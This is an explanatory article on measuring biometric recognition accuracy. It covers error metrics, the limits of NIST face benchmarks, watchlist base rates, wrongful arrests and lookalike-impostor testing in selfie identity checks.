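# Measuring how well biometric systems hold up outside benchmark tests

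## How a biometric system decides, and how its errors are counted

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, most often from the face, fingerprint, iris or voice. People unlock phones with it, banks use it to open accounts for customers they never meet, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to identify people in photographs. Vendors usually sell these systems on accuracy figures, which usually come from a closed benchmark, where testers compare algorithms on a fixed set of stored samples using a fixed scoring rule. To judge how well such a figure supports a claim that a system is secure, readers need to know how the system decides and what the testers counted as an error.

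### From a sample to a decision

Suppose a customer opens a bank account on a phone by photographing an identity card and taking a selfie. The selfie is the sample, and the portrait on the card is the reference, the record that the system compares it with. Software first checks the quality of the selfie and prompts the customer to take another if the face is too dark or blurred. Another check, presentation attack detection, looks for signs that the camera faced a printed photo, a screen or a mask. The system then finds and aligns the face, and a neural network converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The same network converts the portrait. A comparison function computes a similarity score from the two embeddings, and if the score is above a set value, the threshold, the system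 classifies the two pictures as the same person.

The order of the early steps varies between products. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for accuracy tests, puts the conversion into numbers before the quality and attack checks. Enrolment, which creates a person's reference, follows much the same steps and stores the result.

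Different algorithms' scores have no common scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118 and a 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored it at 6803.72, both strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored it at 0.562, which was a failed match. A score is strong if comparisons of two different people rarely reach it. Such comparisons reach the Paravision and Idemia scores fewer than 5 times in 10 million, and the NEC score about 2 times in 1,000. The system's owner sets the threshold for treating two photographs as the same person, which is a policy decision.

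In a presentation attack, an attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a photo, a mask or an artificial finger. Grother distinguishes impersonation, which needs a high score against somebody else's record, from evasion, which needs a low score against the attacker's own. Detectors of these attacks have their own error rates. APCER is the share of attacks they classify as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine users they classify as attackers. IAPAR is the share of impersonation attempts that get past both the detector and the matcher.

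An attacker can also bypass the sensor and feed a false image, video or sound directly into the software, which is called an injection attack. The standard for testing attack detectors, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device, so a good result under it doesn't show whether a system can resist injection attacks.

The matcher itself can also fail. It may score two different people as similar, or an attacker may construct an adversarial example, an input altered by optimisation so that the model gets the wrong result. The attacker still has to deliver this input, either by showing a physical object to the camera or by inserting a file into the system after the camera.

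### One-to-one, one-to-many

In verification, the system checks the bank customer's claim to be a particular person against one record. Identification involves no such claim, so the system searches a whole database for records that resemble the sample.

What counts as a security failure also depends on the claim. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), the guide from which much of the current standard descends, distinguishes people who claim to be known to a system from people who claim to be unknown to it. At an office door, people claim to be known, and a cheat gets in if the system wrongly matches them to someone enrolled. In a welfare scheme that takes only new applicants, people claim to be unknown, and someone applying again under a new name succeeds if the system misses their old record. A system that almost never matches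 strangers by mistake may therefore still be easy to defraud.

Some identification systems report only the records that score above a threshold, which may be none. Others return a fixed number of candidates, eight in Grother's illustration, whatever their scores, and leave the decision to a human reviewer. When such a system searches for a person who has no record, it always returns eight wrong candidates, so the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100% and only the reviewer can prevent a wrong identification. A threshold cannot always replace the reviewer. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first in the list but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one.

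A search can be closed-set or open-set. In a closed-set search, everyone searched for has a record in the database, so the only possible error is missing the right one. In an open-set search, the person may have no record, and the correct answer may be "nobody". (A closed benchmark is a fixed collection of samples, which can be used for either kind of search.) Most academic work assumes a closed set, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), while real deployments have to handle open-set searches. The paper connects this gap to false arrests in which the top-ranked person was innocent because the person in the photograph was not in the database, an error that a closed-set test cannot detect. NIST's fingerprint search test, *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)*, is open-set, and ISO/IEC requires every identification test to include people without a record.

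### The error rates

Older writing on the subject is hard to compare because authors used the same words for opposite things. Mansfield and Wayman noted that when a system wrongly matched a sample to another person's record, the access-control literature called it a false acceptance and the literature on large identification systems often called it a false rejection. Counting at the level of single comparisons removes the confusion. For a threshold $T$:

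$$\text{FMR}(T) = \frac{\text{comparisons of different people scoring at or above } T}{\text{all comparisons of different people}}$$

$$\text{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\text{comparisons of a person with themselves scoring below } T}{\text{all comparisons of a person with themselves}}$$

FMR is the false match rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate. The "different people" in the first formula are normally zero-effort impostors. Each presents their own face or finger in the ordinary way, and the tester compares it with someone else's record. The corresponding figure for a whole access attempt is the false accept rate, which Adler (2007), in *Biometrics System Security*, describes as a measure of how well a system resists attackers who make no effort. The ISO/IEC accuracy standard does not cover deliberate attempts to subvert the system.

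Both rates leave out the samples that never reached the comparison. The failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) is the share of attempts that yield nothing usable, whether because the person could not present the trait, the capture failed, or the quality check refused the result. For a system that allows a single attempt, ISO/IEC combines the rates as follows, where FRR is the share of truthful claims that the system rejects and FAR the share of false claims that it accepts:

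$$\text{FRR} = \text{FTAR} + \text{FNMR}\,(1-\text{FTAR})$$

$$\text{FAR} = \text{FMR}\,(1-\text{FTAR})$$

If 2% of rightful users' attempts fail at capture and 1% of the rest fail at comparison, the system rejects 2.98% of those attempts, about three times the FNMR. The distinction matters because a developer can trade comparison errors for capture failures. Stricter quality control tends to lower both FMR and FNMR but cause more failures to acquire, so a brochure that quotes only FMR and FNMR will show an improvement and leave out the added failures.

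Raising the threshold lowers the FMR but raises the FNMR, because the system rejects more impostors and more rightful users. Lowering it has the opposite effect. Testers show this trade-off by computing both rates at every possible threshold and plotting FNMR against FMR. The result is the error trade-off curve, which the standard calls a detection error trade-off (DET) curve. The FMR axis is usually logarithmic because the rates of practical interest run from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million. At a given FMR, the algorithm with the lower curve is better, but the curves of two algorithms can cross, so which one is better can depend on the FMR.

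A single error rate therefore gives only one of the two coordinates of a point on a curve. Grother cites Apple's claim that Face ID has an FMR of about 1 in 1,000,000, but comparing it with a rival product also requires the matching FNMR. NIST's tests of one-to-one face matching therefore fix the FMR, at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and report the FNMR at that level. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in April 2023, 233 of 503 algorithms had an FNMR below 1% on that basis when they compared carefully posed photos with visa photos.

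### What a search does to a small error rate

An FMR that looks tiny for one comparison can be large for a search. Take an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and a database of 10,000 records, none of which belongs to the person searched for. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 0.9999. If the comparisons are independent, all 10,000 avoid one with probability $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 0.368. The search therefore returns at least one wrong person about 63% of the time. In general, ignoring failures to acquire,

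$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

where $N$ is the number of records and FPIR, the false-positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people without a record that nevertheless return somebody. Its counterpart, FNIR, is the share of searches for people with a record that fail to return it. To bring the FPIR in the example down to 1%, the owner would have to raise the threshold until the FMR was about 1 in a million, and accept whatever FNMR the curve shows at that point.

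When $N$ times FMR is far below 1, FPIR is roughly that product. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats with an FMR of 1 in a million. About one honest visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms.

The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, but it can fail. Comparisons that share a person are correlated. Some search algorithms do not run $N$ separate comparisons, or they adjust each score based on the other records. For these algorithms, the FPIR can stay about constant as the database grows, but ISO/IEC expects misses to rise because similar-looking strangers push the right record down the list.

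The FMR also varies between groups of people. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. Members of the smaller group falsely match one another once in 100,000 comparisons, and members of the larger group once in 10 million. Members of different groups never match each other. A thousand searches from each group then give about 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. An average FMR for the whole population would hide this difference, and would predict the number of false alarms badly if the proportion of searches from each group changed.

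### Three kinds of test

The source of the comparisons matters as much as how testers count them. A technology test runs algorithms on stored samples. It is inexpensive, and anyone who holds the samples can repeat it exactly, so it is the natural way to rank algorithms. But it leaves out the live encounter between a person and a sensor. In a working system, the quality check can require another picture and the screen guides the user into position, neither of which can happen with stored images. Mansfield and Wayman recommend a "Three Bears" rule, under which the test data should be neither too difficult nor too easy for the algorithms under test. This helps testers tell algorithms apart, but it means that the error rate partly reflects the tester's choice of difficulty.

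In a scenario test, volunteers use complete systems in a simulated application. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, for example, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) had 634 paid volunteers photograph themselves on three models of smartphone, under controlled lighting and in an automated selfie workflow. Such a test costs more, and other testers can repeat it only as far as they can recreate the setting and find a similar group of volunteers.

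It also catches errors that a test on stored samples cannot. In a 2022 trial by the US Department of Homeland Security, 575 volunteers walked past cameras in groups of two and four, and the systems had to pick out one good picture of each person and identify them. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that about 97% of the errors came from the camera systems and 3% from the matching algorithms. A technology test of those matchers would have covered only that 3%. Moving groups are hard to photograph, so the proportion would probably be different for one cooperative person at a desk.

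An operational test measures a system in real use, with its real users. The results ought to be the most relevant evidence, but they are the hardest to interpret. Conditions are uncontrolled and vary from site to site, the system often outputs decisions without scores, and the tester may not know who each user really was. The false accept rate is especially hard to establish because an accepted impostor leaves the same log entry as the rightful user. Operational results are also scarce. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that, as of 2023, no independent body was running operational tests across a range of deployments and publishing the results, and that vendors and their customers often kept their own results private.

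### How much a clean result proves

Sometimes a test produces no errors at all. This does not make the error rate zero, and the rule of three gives the size of the remaining doubt. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives, for small $p$,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials one can rule out error rates above 1% and nothing lower. A system that fails once in 200 attempts would come through the same 300 trials without a mark more than a fifth of the time. The rule came into biometrics from general statistics and medicine; the reading list in Iyer (2015) goes back to a note by Thomas Louis in 1981 and a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

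Under this rule, supporting a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, the kind of figure vendors like to quote, takes 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Each comparison must use two new people, so the test needs 60,000 people. Hardly anyone can recruit that many, so testers compare everyone with everyone else, which yields 31,125 pairs from 250 volunteers. This is a reasonable use of the data, but the comparisons are not independent because they all draw on the same 250 people. If the algorithm confuses one volunteer's face with many others, that person alone can cause many false matches. If the sample happens to include nobody like that, the measured FMR will be lower than the population's.

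For this reason, ISO/IEC warns that the rule of three overstates the confidence a biometric test deserves, and treats the number of people as more important than the number of trials. But recruiting more people helps only up to a point, after which choosing the wrong people or surroundings causes more error than testing too few people.

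## Why high benchmark accuracy does not show that a system is secure

Suppose a vendor advertises face recognition that is 99.9% accurate on a benchmark, and a buyer concludes that it will be secure in use. The conclusion needs five assumptions:

1. The test images resemble the ones the system will receive in use.
2. The test database held about as many people as the real one will, and about the same share of the people searched for were really in it.
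3. The developers did not use the test data to build or tune the algorithm.
4. The figure is precise at the threshold the buyer will actually set.
5. The errors that the testers counted are the only ones that can happen.

It is fairer to check these against a strong benchmark than a weak one. For faces, the obvious choice is NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), a continuing test that any developer can enter. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that FRTE has become central to justifying face recognition around the world, including its use by London's Metropolitan Police. They cite reported accuracies as high as 99.95%.

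### Test images and real ones

Developers send NIST their algorithms as compiled software, and NIST runs them on images it does not share. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, the vendor Neurotechnology's summary of NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, covers one algorithm from each of 451 developers. In the table, a lower false non-match rate (FNMR) at the stated false match rate (FMR) is better.

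| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
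| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The mugshot and kiosk rows share an FMR, so they can be compared directly. The best algorithm on mugshots misses one true match in 500. On kiosk photos, the best algorithm misses one in 30 and the median algorithm misses more than one in eight. An advertisement that quotes the mugshot figure is accurate but of little help to someone buying kiosks.

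The kiosk photos are still a fairly mild test, because they show cooperating people in a partly controlled setting. They are hard because no operator attended the capture. Many heads tilt downwards, the frame cuts off part of some faces, and other people sometimes appear in the background. In March 2023 the results also included press-style photographs of people who were not posing, on which the best algorithm missed 2.93%, but NIST no longer reports that category. None of the six categories it now reports consists of street-camera footage.

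Progress on the easy sets has nearly stopped because so little error remains. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the best FNMR on mugshots fell from 0.21% to 0.20%. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, reports that the leading algorithms are converging on these mature tests and that competition is moving to operational performance and difficult capture. Rankings also depend on the type of image. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a new algorithm from the developer ROC ranked fourth on mugshots in March 2026 and fourteenth on turned faces.

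Grother, who presents NIST's face tests, describes a "capture envelope" within which users can expect face recognition to work. The head must be turned or tipped by no more than about 5 degrees, and there are limits on blur, shadow and how much of the face is covered. Good algorithms often succeed well outside this envelope. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people, and ten algorithms searched for it using photographs from other years. A photograph in shadow and one with the head turned 90 degrees both still returned the portrait in first place with a high score. However, this test covered only one face and only missed matches. False matches can also rise outside the envelope. Grother shows two different people scoring as similar when one image measures only 32 by 24 pixels, and a false match rate (FMR) that climbs as the head turns. A threshold that gives an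 FMR of 1 in 100,000 on mugshots may therefore give a higher one on poor images, which would make the system less secure as well as less convenient.

Canmetin and colleagues make the same complaint about FRTE's search tests, in which 14% of the images come from service-desk webcams and the rest are mugshots. They argue that even the webcam pictures are much easier to match than images from a street camera, which can be affected by rain, crowds, sunglasses and motion blur. This criticism seems right for street surveillance, but it matters much less for a bank that compares a careful selfie with an identity card, where the user can retake the picture.

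### How many people, and how many of them are listed

A search gets harder as the database grows. By the mid-2010s, many algorithms scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 dataset of about 13,000 images of 5,000 people. Researchers at the University of Washington built a larger test, MegaFace, with a million images of 690,000 people. IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Faces Challenge Even the Best Facial Recognition Algorithms* reports that Google's FaceNet fell from near-perfect scores to 75% on MegaFace, and other leading algorithms fell from above 90% to below 60%.

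A small test cannot reveal this fall in advance, and a little arithmetic explains why. Take a person who is in the database, and let $q$ be the chance that a randomly chosen stranger's record scores higher than the person's own. If the $N$ strangers in the database score independently, the right record comes first with probability

$$P(\text{first}) = (1-q)^N$$

For a photograph with $q$ of one in a million, this probability is 99% among 10,000 strangers, 37% among a million and practically zero among 100 million. For a better photograph with $q$ of one in a billion, it is almost 100% among 10,000 strangers and still about 90% among 100 million. A test with 10,000 strangers would therefore give nearly the same result for both photographs. Overall accuracy is the average of this probability over everyone searched for, so accuracy at national scale depends on how many people have a $q$ too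 small for the test to measure.

Extrapolating from a small database to a large one therefore requires a model, and Rocher published one in 2025, a scaling law for identification accuracy. Canmetin and colleagues draw on this work to warn that accuracy could fall much further when police search a whole nation. They note that NIST's mugshot database reaches 12 million people, while some deployed systems search hundreds of millions of faces. This forecast deserves some caution, because the algorithms whose accuracy collapsed on MegaFace were from 2016, and current ones find Grother's portrait among 12 million. But a test at 12 million does not establish the accuracy at 300 million, and whoever relies on that accuracy should have to show that it holds up.

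The make-up of the database affects error rates, as does its size. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test on a database of 349,746 people, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. The largest group was nearly nine times the size of the smallest. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database raised false alarms about 200 times as often as such searches for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST warns that these rates do not generalise to other databases, because they depend partly on how many people from each group the database holds.

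Then there is the share of people who are really listed. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are on a police watchlist. The system raises an alert for 90% of listed people and for 0.1% of everyone else. It produces about 9 true alerts and 50 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts point at the wrong person. If $\pi$ is the share of passers-by on the list, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alert rate, then

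$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

which here is about 15%. Had a tester tried the same system on a crowd in which every second person was listed, 99.9% of the alerts would have been correct. To make even half the alerts correct on the real street, the owner would have to cut the false alert rate to about 1 in 5,600 without losing any detections.

An accuracy figure hides these problems. The system in the example makes the right decision about 49,949 of the 50,000 people, so its owner can truthfully call it 99.9% accurate. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate, even though it would miss all ten listed people.

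NIST avoids this problem by reporting false alarms and misses as separate rates, neither of which depends on the proportion of people who are listed. The buyer still has to supply that proportion, which for most uses is a guess.

### Data the developers had already seen

An algorithm can do well on a public dataset because its developers tuned it to that dataset. Anyone could download LFW, try a change and keep it if the score rose. After enough rounds, the score partly measures how closely the algorithm has been fitted to LFW. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, who led the MegaFace project, told IEEE Spectrum that saturated scores on LFW gave "the impression that face recognition is solved".

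The people in the test may also have been in the training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that LFW's images came from captioned Yahoo news stories, and that academic developers generally train on photographs of public figures, such as a set of ten million images of about 100,000 people. The two very likely overlap. It is hard to say how much this inflated scores, and MegaFace doesn't settle the question because it changed the images and the size of the search at once.

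FRTE handles this much better, and of the five assumptions, this is the one it comes closest to satisfying. The 2019 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, as the evaluation was then called, explains that developers submit black-box libraries, and because NIST keeps the images, they cannot train on them. A developer can still submit algorithms every three months, see the scores, and continue with whichever approach scored best. On a set with more than a million people, picking the luckiest of a few dozen submissions should inflate the score very little. Over several years, though, the whole industry can drift towards methods that suit mugshots and visa photographs, and a better score on those need not mean a better score elsewhere.

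### Precision at the threshold in use

Many academic papers summarise an algorithm with a single number that ignores the threshold altogether. The usual one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows the true match rate, which is 1 minus FNMR, at every FMR from 0 to 1, and the area is its average:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{TMR}(u)\,du$$

where $u$ is the FMR. The trouble is that the average gives every FMR equal weight. A bank might tolerate an FMR of 1 in 1,000 at most, yet 99.9% of the range lies above that, where no bank would operate. Imagine two algorithms. One accepts only half of rightful users at any FMR up to 1 in 1,000, and all of them above it, so its AUC is 0.9995. The other accepts 99% of rightful users at every FMR, so its AUC is 0.99. The first wins on AUC and would lock out half the bank's customers.

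This also happens with real algorithms. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) tested seven openly available matchers for face, voice, iris and fingerprint. On LFW, FaceNet had a higher AUC than ArcFace, another face matcher, but ArcFace recognised more people at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Both differences were statistically significant. In line with the existing ISO/IEC standard, Ahmed and Imtiaz recommend reporting the FNMR at a stated FMR, the full error trade-off curve and an interval of uncertainty on every value. NIST's one-to-one tables report the FNMR at a stated FMR. Papers that lead with AUC, or with the equal error rate (the point where FMR and FNMR are equal), don't give buyers this figure, which is the one they need.

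Even the right figure can look more certain than it is, because the same people appear in many of the comparisons behind it. Ahmed and Imtiaz drew a million different-speaker comparisons from 40 speakers, who form only 780 distinct pairs. They calculated their intervals by resampling comparisons, not people, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Their finding about faces is more reliable because it rests on 1,680 people.

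Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, gives a formula for how much too narrow. Suppose a tester has one image of each of $m$ people and compares all of them with each other, and the true false match rate is $\alpha$. Each person also has an individual false match rate against strangers. Let $\kappa$ be the variance of those individual rates divided by the square of their average, so that $\kappa$ is zero if everyone is equally easy to confuse. Then

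$$\frac{\text{true standard error}}{\text{standard error if pairs were independent}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{2(m-2)\,\kappa\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

A test with 1,000 people and an FMR of 1 in 10,000 has 499,500 pairs and about 50 false matches. If 1% of the population causes all the false matches, because each of these people resembles about one stranger in 200, then $\kappa$ is about 24.5 and the ratio is about 2.4. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 14% of the estimate, when the real one is about 34%. The real error is larger because the sample will contain about ten of these easily confused people but could well contain six or fourteen, and the number of false matches rises and falls with them. With 10,000 people the estimate improves, but the ratio rises to about 7, so the stated interval is even more misleading.

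In Khazem's experiments, a method that treated pairs as independent was meant to keep false accepts below a limit in 95% of cases, but they exceeded the limit in up to 55% of cases. The experiments used pictures of products, landmarks, birds and cars, not faces, so the failure rate may be different for biometric systems. The formula still applies to them because it depends only on some people being more easily confused with others, which biometric researchers have documented since the 1990s.

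At very low error rates, mistakes in the labels matter too. Grother attributes some of the highest scores between people labeled as different in NIST's mugshots to one person being recorded under two identities, and others to twins and siblings. The opposite mistake, labeling images as the same person when they are not, inflates the miss rate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports that correcting for unsuitable images, including tattoos and faces printed on T-shirts, lowered every algorithm's miss rate. These corrections make the algorithms look better, so label errors are no reason to suspect that the leading algorithms are worse than their scores. However, a difference between 0.20% and 0.22% may reflect the labels more than the algorithms.

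### Errors outside the count

The first four assumptions concern whether the measured error rates are right for the buyer's setting. Even if they are exactly right, the FMR covers only zero-effort impostors, who do not try to imitate anyone, so it does not measure how often a deliberate attack succeeds.

The better a matcher recognises a user under odd lighting and at odd angles, the more readily it will match a photograph of that user that an attacker holds up on paper or on a screen. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the attack detector, which the accuracy test does not include. The same is true of injected video and adversarial examples. An attacker may also choose a victim they resemble or recruit a lookalike. A false match rate of 1 in a million does not limit the success rate of any of these attacks, which could be 1% or 90% with the same benchmark score.

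This is why the fifth assumption is the weakest for security. Better images, larger databases and wider confidence intervals would fix the other four, but even a perfect accuracy test would leave the fifth false. NIST makes a similar distinction by testing attack detection, twins and morphed photographs (two people's faces blended into one image) separately from its accuracy rankings.

Benchmark accuracy also leaves out human error. The Federation of American Scientists points out that having a person check the algorithm's candidates is a weak safeguard, because algorithms are often more accurate than people, and the cases an algorithm gets wrong tend to be hard ones that a person may not be able to correct either.

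### What police deployments add

The most discussed record is from London, where independent reviewers of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live face recognition could confirm only 8 of 42 alerts as correct, or about 19%, in a review cited by Canmetin and colleagues. This figure does not prove critics' claim that the technology performs far worse than in the laboratory, although the claim may be true. The worked example above had a similar share of correct alerts with a false alert rate of only 0.1%. Estimating the false alert rate in London would require the number of faces scanned, and estimating misses would require the number of listed people who walked past. The review does show that officers and passers-by were subject to a system whose alerts reviewers usually could not confirm.

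*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match. At the 0.1% rate in the example, they would have had about 500. The true rate could be as high as about 1 in 105,000, at 95% confidence, but even that is excellent. However, the trial led to no arrests directly from face recognition. Perhaps no wanted people passed the cameras, or perhaps the system missed them. The low false alert rate doesn't show which, because any system will give few false alerts if its match threshold is high enough.

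Tests with planted volunteers can measure how often a system misses people, because the tester knows who walked past. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested algorithms in live settings, and its report is central evidence for the Metropolitan Police's deployment. Canmetin and colleagues credit the report with going beyond NIST's stored images, but object that the test included too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, even though police have stopped schoolchildren after alerts.

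In the United States, the evidence is mostly individual cases. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to mistaken face recognition, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, accused of an assault, after a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail, accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

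These cases show that a bad match can lead to someone being jailed, and that the people meant to catch the error sometimes don't. They don't give an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it, but dividing nine by that or any other number would be meaningless, because the nine are only the cases that came to light nationwide and nobody knows how many did not. The cases also don't show how much of the blame belongs to the algorithm and how much to the investigators. Gatlin's picture was unusable however well the algorithm scored on benchmarks, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence.

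These failures also differ from attacks because nobody was trying to fool the system. The police record therefore contains very little evidence about whether such systems can resist attackers.

### The case for fixed tests

Benchmarks do have some advantages over field trials. A fixed test on secret images gives every developer the same task, so differences in score reflect the algorithms and not the weather or the crowd. NIST can repeat the test exactly on a new algorithm years later. The test can include more than a million people, while a trial with volunteers might manage several hundred. It is also free and open to developers worldwide. No field trial has all of these properties, and most cannot count misses.

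The rankings also help buyers. On kiosk photos the best algorithm misses 3.34% and the median one 13.17%, so a buyer who chooses well can avoid about three quarters of the misses. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk in itself and recommends contracts that allow regular replacement. Only a repeatable test can show how much a replacement would improve accuracy. Such tests are more useful for ruling systems out than for approving them, because an algorithm that fails on cooperative, well-lit faces is very unlikely to do better in a car park at night. NIST has begun to do something similar. New entrants to its search test must first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

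NIST has been open about the limits. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother says in his talk that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. He also says that a face recognition search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the earlier photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is reasonable. Even then, he adds caveats for twins, covered faces, demographic differences and attacks.

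Marketing tends to leave out those conditions. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its top result in NIST's search test that August under a headline about "leadership in trusted biometrics", and called the evaluation one of the industry's most "operationally relevant". The result is real and matters to customers choosing between search algorithms, but a ranking on stored images supports only part of the broader claim that a biometric system can be trusted.

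Canmetin and colleagues accept that benchmarks are invaluable for tracking progress, so they disagree with NIST less than it first appears. They want tests designed for particular uses, legally binding accuracy thresholds for high-stakes uses, and secure access for independent researchers to data from real deployments. Access to this data would probably help most, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether a system that raises few alerts is accurate or is missing people. The data would still do little to measure attacks, because successful impostors are rarely recorded as impostors, so testers have to attempt attacks themselves.

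## False matches when the impostor is chosen

The cheapest way for a thief to attack a bank's selfie check is to search a pile of stolen identity cards for the portrait that looks most like them, then take an ordinary selfie without a mask or software. The card is genuine and the face is live, so an attack detector has nothing to detect and only the matcher can stop the thief. The ordinary false match rate (FMR) is a poor guide to how well the matcher will do, because it describes zero-effort impostors. NIST's tests simulate these by pairing people at random, regardless of national origin, sex and age. Many of the pairs are therefore ones a thief would never choose, such as a young man and an old woman.

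### Impostors of the same sex, age and ethnicity

The simplest correction is to keep the formula and restrict the pairs. Call two different people a matched pair if they share sex, age group and ethnicity. Then

$$\text{FMR}_{\text{matched}}(T) = \frac{\text{matched pairs scoring at or above } T}{\text{all matched pairs}}$$

Testers define the demographic groups differently. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) used country, sex and five age groups, and compared eight ways of pairing impostors, from random pairing to pairing people who match on all three. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses race instead of country. One set of NIST slides describes FMR itself as measured on pairs of the same sex, age and ethnicity, so anyone comparing two published FMRs should check how the impostors were chosen.

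Different people of the same gender and race get higher similarity scores because face algorithms partly rely on features that groups share. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial face algorithms and one iris algorithm on 333 volunteers. All five face algorithms showed this effect, and the iris algorithm did not. Grouping by gender and race accounted for only about 10% of the variation in face scores, but false matches come from the extreme top of the range, where a small upward shift can push many more pairs over the threshold. Removing the parts of the scores that grouped people this way reduced the effect, but it also brought same-person and different-person scores closer together.

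How far the matched rate exceeds the ordinary one also depends on who took part in the test. If a share $s$ of random pairs happen to be matched, those pairs alone contribute $s \times \text{FMR}_{\text{matched}}$ to the ordinary FMR, so

$$\frac{\text{FMR}_{\text{matched}}}{\text{FMR}} \le \frac{1}{s}$$

In a group made up only of women of one age group and ethnicity, every pair is demographically matched, so the false match rate (FMR) for matched pairs equals the FMR for all pairs. The ratio between these two rates therefore depends on the mix of people, and a ratio measured on a mixed group of volunteers doesn't carry over to customers with a different mix. The matched FMR itself should carry over better.

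### Selfies against identity documents

Recent figures come from DHS's Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which 16 commercial systems compared selfies with the portraits on US state identity documents. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers took part, using three phone models. The results of the selfie-matching track came out in January 2026 (a separate track covers attack detection).

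Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's FMR was 11 times higher for impostors who resembled their victims in age, sex and race than for random ones. Only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates against the similar impostors, although ten met all of DHS's ordinary minimum standards. At least three of those ten therefore had unacceptable rates against similar impostors, and a buyer who looked only at the ordinary standards would not have known.

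Paravision, one of the companies tested, says in its press release *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* that DHS's minimum standard was an FMR of at most 0.05% and its goal was 0.01%. Three systems met the goal against similar impostors, but only Paravision's also met every other goal. The other two illustrate why the matched FMR should be reported with a false non-match rate (FNMR). A system that rejects most people will also reject most lookalikes, and three vendors in the rally had FNMRs above 50%.

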